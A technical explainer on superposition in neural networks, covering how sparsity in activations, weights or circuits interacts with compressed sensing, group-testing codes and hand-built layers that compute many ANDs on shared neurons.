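# Can models that are sparse in the neuron basis still hide computation in superposition?

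## Neurons, features and three meanings of "sparse"

Superposition lets a neural network represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property is represented by a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. This is mostly a nuisance in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks from their weights and activations, because anyone who examines a single neuron sees a mixture of unrelated properties. Several groups have therefore trained networks with few active neurons or few connections, hoping that each neuron will end up with one meaning. Whether these "sparse" networks are free of superposition depends on what is sparse in them.

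### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A layer of a network takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer then computes h = ReLU(Wx + b). Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The neuron basis describes the layer's state by these activations, with one coordinate per neuron.

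Other coordinates would describe the same state just as completely. For example, two activations fix a point in a plane, and measuring that point along tilted axes loses no information. The neuron axes are special only because the ReLU acts along them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words and don't pass through such a function. If the embeddings are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse, the network behaves exactly as before, although the coordinates have changed. This no longer works with a ReLU between the two matrices, because clipping the entries of a transformed vector is different from clipping the entries of the original. A basis that the architecture singles out in this way is called "privileged". A privileged basis gives features a reason to line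 up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain both kinds of space. Every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream through one linear map and adding its result back through another. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on one token at a time. They map the stream up to a larger set of neurons, apply the elementwise nonlinearity, and map the result back down. The MLP neurons therefore form a privileged basis, while the stream in principle has none.

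In practice, though, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which randomly oriented features would not produce. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding error as causes, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each coordinate.

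The stream is also narrow. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network represents or computes: that the text is in French, say, or that a bracket is still open. The word has resisted a tighter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one of them in mind, roughly whatever a sufficiently large network would give a neuron of its own. Their picture is linear. Feature i has a direction wᵢ in the space of activations, and when several features are present with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the layer's state is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

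A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement along one picks up a little of the others. This error is called interference. Superposition also requires that the features be recoverable, because features that can't be recovered are not represented in any useful sense. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by two conditions: every feature in the set overlaps with at least one other, and a single decoder (a function from the layer's state to the feature values) recovers each feature to within a stated tolerance. A few features in a layer with many dimensions can meet both conditions, but superposition in the usual sense also requires more features than dimensions.

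Shi and colleagues work out in full the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the dimension stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder made of ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) gets both features right unless they occur together, when they cancel and the decoder reports neither. With p = 0.05 that happens once in 400 inputs on average, and the decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder explains at most half, however rare the features are. Storing one feature perfectly and always decoding the other as 0 gives a total expected squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for storing the difference and using the ReLU decoder.

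Small networks can learn such codes by themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained small models to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, with a ReLU on the output. In one experiment there were 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature counted for 0.7 times as much as the one before. When every feature was always present, the model represented the five most important at right angles to one another and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it began to represent extra ones, at first in opposed pairs like the one above and then in more crowded arrangements. The same model without the final ReLU never did this. Rarity makes extra features worth representing because each one lowers the error whenever it occurs, while interference between two features raises the error mainly when both are active. A negative bias followed by a ReLU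 can also remove small amounts of interference.

"Sparse" in this experiment describes the data. A sparse feature is absent from most inputs, and superposition is useful when features are sparse in this sense. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Researchers also impose a different kind of sparsity, on the network itself, in the hope of removing superposition, but with the same data the model still benefits from having features share neurons.

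### Why a mixed neuron proves little

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. When there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to at least two features, so superposition in the neuron basis produces polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, even with only two neurons.

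Take two features, a and b, and let the first neuron's activation be (a − b)/√2 and the second's (a + b)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two features fit in two dimensions without interference, because their directions are still perpendicular, only rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. The sum of the activations divided by √2 is exactly a, and the second activation minus the first, divided by √2, is exactly b. (A ReLU would clip the first neuron whenever b exceeds a, but a large enough positive bias prevents this, and Elhage and colleagues found such biases in some of their toy models.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons, which can appear even when there are enough neurons for all the features.

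By contrast, a layer of four neurons can store six features by using a different pair of neurons for each. Neurons 1 and 2 both take the value 1 when the first feature is present, neurons 1 and 3 do so for the second, and so on through all six pairs. The set of neurons that fires for a feature is its codeword. The reader for the feature with codeword {1, 2} computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) from the activations n₁ and n₂. All six such readers are correct as long as only one feature is present at a time. If the features {1, 2} and {3, 4} occur together, all four neurons fire and all six readers output 1, although four of the features are absent. Each neuron fires for three features, and no change of axes can undo this mixing, because four dimensions cannot hold six perpendicular directions.

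So looking at what makes a neuron fire can suggest superposition where there is none, and it can also miss superposition that is there. Elhage and colleagues noticed that many neurons in one of their models had a large weight from one feature and small weights from a few others. The strongest activations of such a neuron would nearly all come from its main feature, and only the weaker ones would look mixed. In language models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that individual neurons are polysemantic across their broad activation range, but that their top activations can be as clean as those of units trained to be interpretable. Shi and colleagues cite a result that is a bigger problem for this test: the inputs that most strongly activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activated real neurons.

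### Storing features and computing new ones

The four-neuron code stores six features but does no nonlinear work on them. Six readers do that work, with one ReLU each. Computation in superposition is a stronger phenomenon, in which functions share neurons so that a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Storing features does not guarantee such computation. As Shi and colleagues point out, a code can preserve a list of yes-or-no inputs without computing which pairs of them are both true.

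*Toy Models of Superposition* trains a model to compute the absolute value of each feature, which a network can build from two neurons as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Given three features and six neurons, the model learned this solution, with a positive and a negative neuron for each feature. Elhage and colleagues then used 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle only 20 features separately. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but several when they were sparse enough, and the model then computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons still served a single feature, usually one of the most important, while others became highly polysemantic. Someone who inspected only the neurons for the most important features could therefore miss the superposition elsewhere in the layer.

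For models that are sparse in the neuron basis, superposition in computation is a harder problem than superposition in storage. Even if the residual stream stores features in superposition, each neuron that reads from it may still be dedicated to one function. If the neurons also share the computation, no single neuron performs a given function.

### Three things that can be sparse

Interpretability researchers deal with superposition in two ways. One is to leave the network unchanged and look for directions that are easier to interpret than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A transcoder has the same wide, sparse form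 but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation instead of describing its activations. The other way is to keep the neuron basis and argue that it is, or can become, sparse enough to interpret directly. This argument takes three forms.

**Activation sparsity** means that few neurons are active on each input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, impose it with TopK, a rule that keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Their main model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which eight fire for each token. They expect a wide layer with a small K to push each neuron to specialise. But TopK limits only how many neurons fire at once, not how many features a neuron may serve across a dataset. TopK with K = 2 would leave the four-neuron code above unchanged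 whenever a single feature is present. With 8,192 neurons, there are roughly 5 × 10²⁶ different sets of eight. If superposition remained in such a layer, the active neurons would have to be read in combination, and the same neuron would appear in the codewords of unrelated features. However, a layer that wide may have little need to share neurons between features.

**Few nonzero weights.** Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand. (They also kept only one activation in four nonzero, so their models are mildly sparse in the previous sense too.) They argue that because each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream, training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons or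 coordinates. The toy code supports this argument, since six features with two-neuron codewords need twelve incoming weights, while six dedicated neurons need only six. Dedicated neurons are therefore the better option when connections are scarce and neurons are plentiful. Gao and colleagues could create these conditions by widening their models while holding the number of nonzero weights, called L0, fixed. If neurons are scarce too, superposition may become the better option again. It would then take the form of short codewords, with each neuron keeping a handful of connections that belong to different features. A single weight might also serve several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives this as a reason why the weights of ordinary networks are hard to interpret one by one.

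**Few neurons needed to explain a behaviour.** Here nobody has to constrain the network at all. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections offered as the explanation of one behaviour, and researchers test it by ablation: they replace the activations of units with zero, or with their average over a dataset, and see what changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should favour "are" over "is". Their score m is the gap between the model's outputs for the right and the wrong verb, and they measure faithfulness as

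(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The same fraction, computed with only the circuit ablated, should be 0. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons came close to both targets. Circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs, in the coordinates of the residual stream, were about a hundred times larger than circuits built from neurons.

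A faithfulness score of this kind compares outputs on one task. Suppose a task involves only the feature with codeword {1, 2} in the four-neuron layer. Neurons 1 and 2 form a perfect circuit for it, because ablating the other two neurons changes nothing, while ablating these two removes the behaviour. Each of them also helps represent two other features, but no input from the task will reveal this. A small circuit can therefore consist of heavily shared neurons, as long as the other features that use them are inactive on the inputs tested.

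Even if every neuron in a layer were monosemantic, features could still interfere between layers. In the model of Korznikov and colleagues, 8,192 neurons in each layer write to a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues more generally that even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them would interfere because they have to pass through the narrow stream. In the small transformer it examines, which also has a 256-dimensional stream, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the model's predictions worse whenever it has any effect, and the note attributes it to the compression of the stream.

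To judge whether a sparse model can hide computation in superposition, we therefore have to specify both the sparsity constraint and the part of the network we mean. The constraint may force each feature, and each function computed from it, onto its own neuron, or it may still permit a shared code among neurons in the same layer or elsewhere in the network.

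## What compressed sensing says about sparse codes

If codewords can share neurons, a layer in which few neurons fire can still hold more features than it has neurons, as long as a decoder can work out which features produced a given pattern. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of when such decoding is possible. Engineers use it to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries, which works when most entries are zero.

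Suppose a layer has m neurons and represents n features, where n is greater than m and at most k features are active (nonzero) on any one input. If x is the list of feature values, the neurons' activations are y = Ax, where column i of the matrix A is the direction of feature i. For a code like the four-neuron one, column i has a one for each neuron in the codeword and zeros elsewhere. The decoder has to find x from y. The m equations alone can't determine the n unknowns, but there may be only one solution with at most k nonzero entries.

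An engineer usually designs A and therefore knows it. For a trained network, researchers first have to estimate A from the activations, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The guarantees below concern what a good code can achieve once A is known.

### Coherence and restricted isometry

No decoder can succeed if two different sparse lists produce the same activations. In the four-neuron code, features {1, 2} and {3, 4} together give the same activations as {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Two lists with k active features each differ in at most 2k places, so A must not send any nonzero list with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero. Checking this directly means going through an enormous number of combinations, so mathematicians use stronger conditions that imply it.

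The simplest condition on A is low coherence. Scale every column of A to length 1. The coherence μ is then the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. Suppose feature values lie between −1 and 1, and the reader for feature i takes the inner product of y with column i. Each of the other active features adds an error of at most μ, so the total error is at most kμ. If kμ is below one half and features are either 0 or 1, a threshold at one half separates the active features from the rest.

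Anyone who has the directions can compute μ, and the guarantee assumes nothing else about them. But it covers only a small number of active features. By the Welch bound, μ is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is close to 1/√m when features far outnumber neurons. With 10,000 neurons, μ can't be much below 0.01, so the guarantee covers fewer than 50 active features, even with the best arrangement of directions. For the guarantee to cover k active features, m has to grow like k². Shi and colleagues note that this is a limit on guarantees based on coherence, and that a better argument might cover more active features.

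The restricted isometry property (RIP) is such an argument. It requires A to nearly preserve the length of every sparse list:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every x with at most k nonzero entries.

If this holds for lists with 2k nonzero entries and some δ below 1, two different k-sparse lists can't produce the same y, because their difference keeps a nonzero length. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) recounts that when δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, there is also a practical way to find x. The method, ℓ1 minimization, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that fit y. Small errors in y then cause only small errors in the answer.

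Suitable random matrices have the property with high probability once the number of measurements, m, is of order k log(n/k). The logarithm can be interpreted by counting bits, since the number of bits needed to name which k of n features are active also grows roughly like k log(n/k). For example, naming 8 active features out of a million takes about 144 bits.

However, the RIP is hard to verify for a given large matrix, and trained networks are not random. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 matrices from released models: 24 SAE dictionaries and the output weights of 16 MLP layers. Random matrices of the same shapes came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum of interference for a linear readout, while the released ones were 0.6% to 20% above it. In the released matrices, some feature also became unreadable by any linear rule with 4 to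 40 fewer active features than in the random ones. SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed close to the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned. These are worst-case measurements, and they don't show that the features are unreadable in normal use. But they are a reason to check guarantees for random matrices before applying them to trained networks.

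### What a single layer can read

ℓ1 minimization solves an optimization problem over all n features for every input. A neuron only takes a weighted sum, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out what recovery costs under this restriction. (They write m for the number of features and d for the number of neurons; here n and m keep their meanings.) They ask for one linear map that recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1, with an error below ε on every feature.

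A width of order k² log n is enough, since random directions then have coherence below ε/k. This is close to the best possible, because any choice of directions and readers needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) · log(n/k), provided that ε is larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√n. The proof uses the table of inner products between all n readers and all n feature directions. The table should be close to the identity matrix, which has rank n, but its rank is at most the width m. If m is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some reader has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of them interfere with the same sign, and switching those on together produces an error above ε.

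Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change this. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any decoder that applies a threshold to a weighted sum, provided the features are either on or off and k is below √n. The ReLU decoder that read two features from one dimension isn't a counterexample, because the bound applies to decoders that never fail, and that one failed when both features were active.

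Far fewer neurons are provably enough if rare failures are allowed. Vompa fixes one set of active features in advance, draws the directions at random, and asks how often a linear readout gets any feature wrong by more than ε. A width of order k log n is enough to make this rare. For a million features with eight active at strength 1, and an error limit of one half, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 16,500 neurons for a 99% chance that every combination of eight is readable. Vompa's formula gives about 1,200 neurons for a 99% chance that one given combination is readable. Both widths are proven to be sufficient, but the true requirements may be lower.

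*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* has a small example of the same gap. It places 50 features in 25 dimensions so that all pairs of directions overlap equally, apart from sign, and reads them with a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU. Its exact test guarantees recovery only for sets of up to three active features, but the set of six that the paper plots is also recovered perfectly.

| Decoder | Neurons, up to constant factors | What it covers |
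|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n is enough; (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary | Every combination of k features, to a fixed accuracy |
| One linear map, then a bias and a ReLU | The same amount is necessary | Every combination of k on-or-off features |
| One linear map, random directions | k log n is enough | Any one combination, with high probability |
| ℓ1 minimization | k log(n/k) is enough | Every combination, exactly, if A has the RIP |

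Most of the quadratic requirement therefore comes from ruling out rare bad combinations of features. Training usually minimizes an average error, so the lower, typical-case figure is probably the better guide to what a network could use. This would change if the bad combinations were common in the data, as they might be when related features tend to occur together.

Elhage and colleagues point out that their toy models decode with much less computation than compressed sensing allows, so those models can't store more features in a given width than the compressed sensing bounds permit. A deep network can decode in more than one step. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative sparse decoder over several layers, and infers that a language model could pack features too densely for a standard SAE to recover, because the SAE's encoder is only a linear map followed by a nonlinearity.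 So later layers may be able to decode a feature even when a linear probe fails to.

### Sparse connections are enough

The random matrices above are dense, connecting every feature to every neuron. Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) proved in *Combining geometry and combinatorics* that matrices made almost entirely of zeros work just as well, up to constant factors. A network with few connections could therefore still use such codes.

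Their matrices contain only zeros and ones. Each column has on the order of log(n/k) ones, and there are on the order of k log(n/k) rows, as in the dense case. Each column is one feature's codeword, which is short and lengthens slowly as the number of possible features grows. With eight active features, increasing the number of possible features from a thousand to a million raises log₂(n/k) from about 7 to about 17.

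The ones in the matrix have to be well spread across the neurons. If every codeword has w neurons and no two overlap, a group of s features touches ws neurons. The matrix comes from an expander graph if every group of s features, for s up to 2k, touches at least (1 − ε)ws neurons, for a small ε. Codewords can then share neurons, but those in a small group can't overlap much in total. Berinde and colleagues show that, under this condition, the difference between two lists of feature values with the same activations can't be concentrated on k features. Any other list that fits the activations therefore has a larger sum of absolute values than the true sparse list, so ℓ1 minimization returns the true one. By their formula, an ε below one sixth is small enough.

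Sparse matrices of zeros and ones cannot have the ordinary RIP unless m is at least of order k². But they have a version that uses the sum of absolute values instead of Euclidean length, which is enough for recovery. In experiments with 200 features and eight ones per column, ℓ1 minimization succeeded and failed at about the values of k and m that theory predicts for dense Gaussian matrices.

So a weight-sparse network can have few connections per feature and still use superposition. Placing the connections at random produces good expanders, but whether training also produces them is an empirical question. One layer still can't perform ℓ1 minimization, but simple thresholds are enough if the codewords are arranged more regularly.

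### Twelve features on nine neurons

Number nine neurons from 1 to 9 and write them in three rows of three. Twelve features each use three neurons, as follows:

- the rows {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9};
- the columns {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} and {3, 6, 9};
- the falling diagonals {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 7} and {3, 4, 8}, which wrap around the edges;
- the rising diagonals {3, 5, 7}, {1, 6, 8} and {2, 4, 9}, which also wrap.

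Mathematicians call this arrangement an affine plane and the codewords its lines. Lines in the same family are parallel, meaning they share no neuron, while any two lines from different families share exactly one neuron. Every neuron lies on four lines, so it fires for four features.

Suppose each active feature adds 1 to each of its three neurons, and the reader for a feature sums those three activations. An active feature's sum is at least 3. Each active feature adds at most 1 to an inactive feature's sum, so with two features active, an inactive feature's sum is at most 2. A threshold of 2.5 therefore recovers any one or two active features without error. For example, if {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 7} are active, neuron 1 has activation 2, and neurons 2, 3, 4 and 7 have activation 1. The two active features have sums of 4, and no other sum exceeds 2.

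If all three rows are active, every neuron is at 1 and every line sums to 3, so all twelve readers classify their feature as active. A better decoder can't fix this, because the three columns also set every neuron to 1, and so does each family of diagonals. Four different sets of features therefore produce the same layer state.

Such collisions are rare, and a better reader fails only because of them. This reader subtracts one third of the total activity of all nine neurons from its own sum. An active feature then contributes 2 to its own reader, nothing to the reader of any line it crosses, and −1 to the readers of the two lines parallel to it. An inactive feature's reader never rises above zero, and an active feature's reader stays above zero unless both of its parallels are active too. A ReLU after this sum therefore correctly identifies 216 of the 220 possible sets of three features,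 and even sets of eight, as long as they contain no complete family. Subtracting the average activity from each neuron leaves each family as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane of its own. Elhage and colleagues found the same triangular arrangement in some of their trained toy models.

### 4,096 features on 256 neurons

The nine-neuron code gains only three features, but a family of codes that Kautz and Singleton described in 1964 gains far more. These codes became a standard tool in group testing, a way to find a few positive samples among many by testing them in pools. A neuron corresponds to a pool, and a feature corresponds to a sample that goes into several pools.

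Tran and Scarlett (2026), in *Improved Constants in the Kautz–Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing*, describe the code through polynomials. Take 256 neurons in 16 blocks of 16. Label the blocks, and the neurons within each block, with the elements of a finite field of size 16, a number system with 16 elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each feature is a polynomial a + bx + cx² with coefficients from this field, which gives 16³ = 4,096 features. In block x, the feature uses the single neuron whose label is the value of its polynomial at x. Every codeword therefore has 16 neurons, one in each block, and every neuron belongs to 256 codewords. (With three blocks of three and straight lines a + bx, the recipe gives nine of the twelve lines above. The missing ones are the blocks themselves.)

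Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree at no more than two points, so two codewords share at most two neurons. If all active features have strength 1, the activations over an active feature's codeword sum to at least 16. With up to seven active features, the sum for an inactive feature is at most 14, so a threshold of 15 recovers the active set exactly. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (Inan, Kairouz and Ozgur, 2017) gives the general rule that recovery is guaranteed for up to (w − 1)/λ active features, rounded down, where w is the number of neurons in each codeword and λ is the largest overlap between two codewords. Eight active features can defeat this code if their codewords overlap an inactive feature's codeword in eight separate pairs of neurons, which cover all 16.

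This reader relies on active features having equal strengths. An active feature at strength 0.5 may sum to only 8, which is less than an inactive feature's sum can reach from seven others. A reader that first checks whether each neuron is on or off, then reports a feature when all of its neurons are on, avoids this problem but needs an extra step.

For that on-or-off reader, Inan and colleagues also describe what happens when codewords have to be short, as in a network with very few connections. If each feature can use at most k neurons, and the code has to handle every set of k active features, then m must equal n, so sharing neurons gains nothing. With k + 1 neurons per feature, about (k + 1)√n neurons are enough. For example, with 1,048,576 features and up to three active at once, the layer needs 1,048,576 neurons if each feature can use at most three, but only about 4,096 if each uses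 four. A limit on connections can therefore remove the benefit of superposition, but allowing one more connection per feature may restore it.

Handling every active set again takes more neurons than handling typical ones. Tran and Scarlett prove that, when active sets are drawn at random, about 1.44 · k log₂ n neurons are enough for the on-or-off reader to be right almost always in large codes of this family, provided that k is at least of order log² n. For codes that must handle every set, the number of neurons needed grows like k².

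All these codes store features and do nothing else with them. Computing new functions on shared neurons is subject to stricter limits.

### How many patterns TopK allows

In the model of Korznikov and colleagues, the choice of which 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons fire can convey about 89 bits, compared with 13 bits for the choice of a single neuron.

The larger number is an upper limit on the information that the choice of active neurons can convey. Suppose there were a million features. Naming any four of them takes about 75 bits and any five about 93, so the choice of neurons alone could identify at most four arbitrary features at a time. The strengths of the active neurons could convey more information. Shi and colleagues make the general point that the amount depends on precision, and that with unlimited precision even a finite number of neurons sets no limit. If a reader could distinguish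 16 levels in each of the eight neurons, the strengths would add another 32 bits.

Codes in which features share neurons fit easily under the ceiling. Dividing the 8,192 neurons into four blocks of 2,048 and applying the Kautz–Singleton construction with straight lines gives 4,194,304 features with four neurons each, and no two features share more than one neuron. Two active features turn on at most eight neurons, so TopK with K = 8 keeps them all, and a threshold at 3 identifies both features. The layer looks extremely sparse by every measure of activation sparsity, but each neuron fires for 2,048 features.

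None of this is evidence that a trained layer uses such a code. A layer with one neuron for each of 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time, also uses all 89 bits. The shared code uses some of those bits to distinguish more features, with fewer active together, so counting patterns can't distinguish the two codes. A network also has limited use for millions of stored features. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only as many linear readers as it has neurons, so it must do more than extract features one at a time. Whether training produces a shared code depends on the data, the loss and the optimizer, and finding out requires examining what the neurons do.

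When K = 1, unlike at larger K, only one neuron fires for each token (a "one-hot" layer), so there are no overlapping combinations of neurons to decode. Two features can still share a neuron, but then only the strength of its activation can distinguish them. If it doesn't, the layer has merged the features, which is not superposition because nothing can recover them separately. If two features are active together, the layer must drop one of them or have a neuron for the pair. Apart from activation strengths, the layer has only 8,192 possible states for each token.

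## Hand-built networks that compute with shared neurons

The codes described so far only store features. Computing a new feature requires a nonlinearity. If two inputs are each 0 or 1, one neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With one neuron per AND, computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 inputs takes 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a far smaller layer that computes the same ANDs, provided that only a few inputs are active at once.

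### Every pairwise AND from random connections

Each input connects to each neuron independently with the same small probability. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1. If c of a neuron's connected inputs are active, the neuron computes ReLU(c − 1), so it stays at 0 until at least two are active. Pairs of inputs share neurons. To tell whether inputs a and b are both active, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

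Take 1,000 inputs, 5,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1. Each neuron then has about 100 inputs, and any two inputs have about 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 50 neurons in common. Suppose that only a and b are active. The 50 or so neurons connected to both output 1 and all the others output 0, so 1% of the layer fires. The readings then depend on how many active inputs a pair contains:

- The reader for {a, b} averages only neurons that output 1, so it gives exactly 1.
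- Another 1,996 pairs contain one active input. The reader for {a, c}, for example, averages about 50 neurons, and each of them also connects to b with probability 0.1. About five of them fire, so the reading is about 0.1 when it should be 0.
- The other 497,503 pairs contain no active input. A neuron in one of these averages fires only if it happens to connect to both a and b, which has probability 0.01, so the readings average 0.01.

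The leakage averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across pairs, so it is usually well below the threshold of one half. There are about a billion ways to choose two active inputs and a pair that contains exactly one of them, and the expected number of false readings across all of these is about 0.2. Most random draws of the connections therefore produce a layer that computes all 499,500 ANDs correctly for every choice of two active inputs.

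This layer computes about 100 functions per neuron, and each neuron fires for about 4,950 different pairs of inputs. It still looks sparse because 1% of its neurons fire, a TopK rule with K = 100 would leave its activations unchanged, and 90% of its input weights are zero.

Leakage grows with the number of active inputs, because each of them gives the wrong neurons another chance to fire.

| | 2 inputs active | 4 inputs active | 8 inputs active |
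|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| Average reading, both inputs of the pair active | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average reading, one input active | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average reading, neither active | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

With eight active inputs, the true pairs still stand out on average, but a threshold halfway between 0.7 and 1.6 would miss a true pair when only two inputs are active. A layer needs more neurons and a lower connection probability to handle both cases with one threshold.

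Sharing neurons can also increase the total number of connections. The shared layer has about 500,000 nonzero input weights, compared with 999,000 for dedicated neurons, but reading one AND from it takes about 50 weights instead of one. If later layers use all 499,500 ANDs separately, reading them takes about 25 million weights instead of half a million.

### How wide the layer has to be

In the example, quadrupling the layer to 20,000 neurons and halving the connection probability to 0.05 keeps 50 neurons per pair but halves the leakage. The error is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the width. The number of inputs affects the error much less. With 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000, the same 5,000 neurons would cover almost 50 million pairs with the same typical leakage, and about 200 of the trillion combinations would give a false reading.

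For n inputs and m neurons, Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log² n/√m, so every pair of inputs shares about log⁴ n neurons, whatever the layer's width. They prove that a width of order log⁸ n/ε² is enough to read every AND with an error below ε, for any fixed limit on the number of active inputs. This width grows more slowly than any power of n, but it is still large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, which is only 20 times smaller than the number of pairs. The example above works with far fewer neurons than the formula requires, so the eighth power probably comes more from the proof than from the construction.

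The same method extends to ANDs of more than two inputs. For three inputs, a bias of −2 makes a neuron activate only when at least three of its inputs are active, and a higher connection probability gives every group of three inputs some neurons in common. A readout can add and subtract ANDs to get other functions. For example, a OR b is a + b − (a AND b). A single layer can therefore make any Boolean function of a few inputs readable.

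So far each input has had its own coordinate, but in a transformer, the inputs to an MLP layer come from the residual stream, where they may already be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by estimating each input with a linear reader and then applying the random connections. Both steps are linear, so one weight matrix can combine them, and the network never computes the n estimates separately. However, the estimates are slightly wrong, and each neuron sums many of them. The theorem for this case requires a width of order √n/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

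The paper's abstract gives n^(2/3) instead of √n for inputs in superposition. The larger exponent matches the paper's requirement when results must be clean enough for further layers to use, so the two figures seem to apply to different cases. For a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, √n is 1,000 and n^(2/3) is 10,000.

### Cleaning up errors between layers

Some error in the estimates is unavoidable. Borobia and colleagues prove that the Welch bound's minimum error of about 1/√m applies to any set of linear readers, including those that don't use the feature directions themselves. If each layer computes with the previous layer's inexact estimates, the errors can grow exponentially with depth.

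Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It estimates each feature and writes the estimate, with random signs, onto a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, where k is the largest number of active features. Without errors, every neuron would hold a whole number. A staircase function built from eight ReLUs then rounds a value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2 if it lies within one third of that number. Its basic step is 3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), which is 0 for x below one third and 1 for x above two thirds. The rounding removes the incoming errors and leaves the features in a new code. The only remaining error is interference from the new code, which is of order √(k/m) up to logarithms.

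This fails if the errors on one neuron add up to more than one third. With 10,000 neurons and four active features, a typical estimate is off by about 0.02. If there are 20,000 features, each neuron combines about 100 estimates. Their errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total error is about 0.2, which the staircase can remove on most neurons. With a million features, each neuron combines about 5,000 estimates, and the total error is about 1.4, which is too large for the staircase to remove. In general, the number of features n has to stay below order m^(3/2), where m is the number of neurons. Equivalently, the width m has to be above order n^(2/3).

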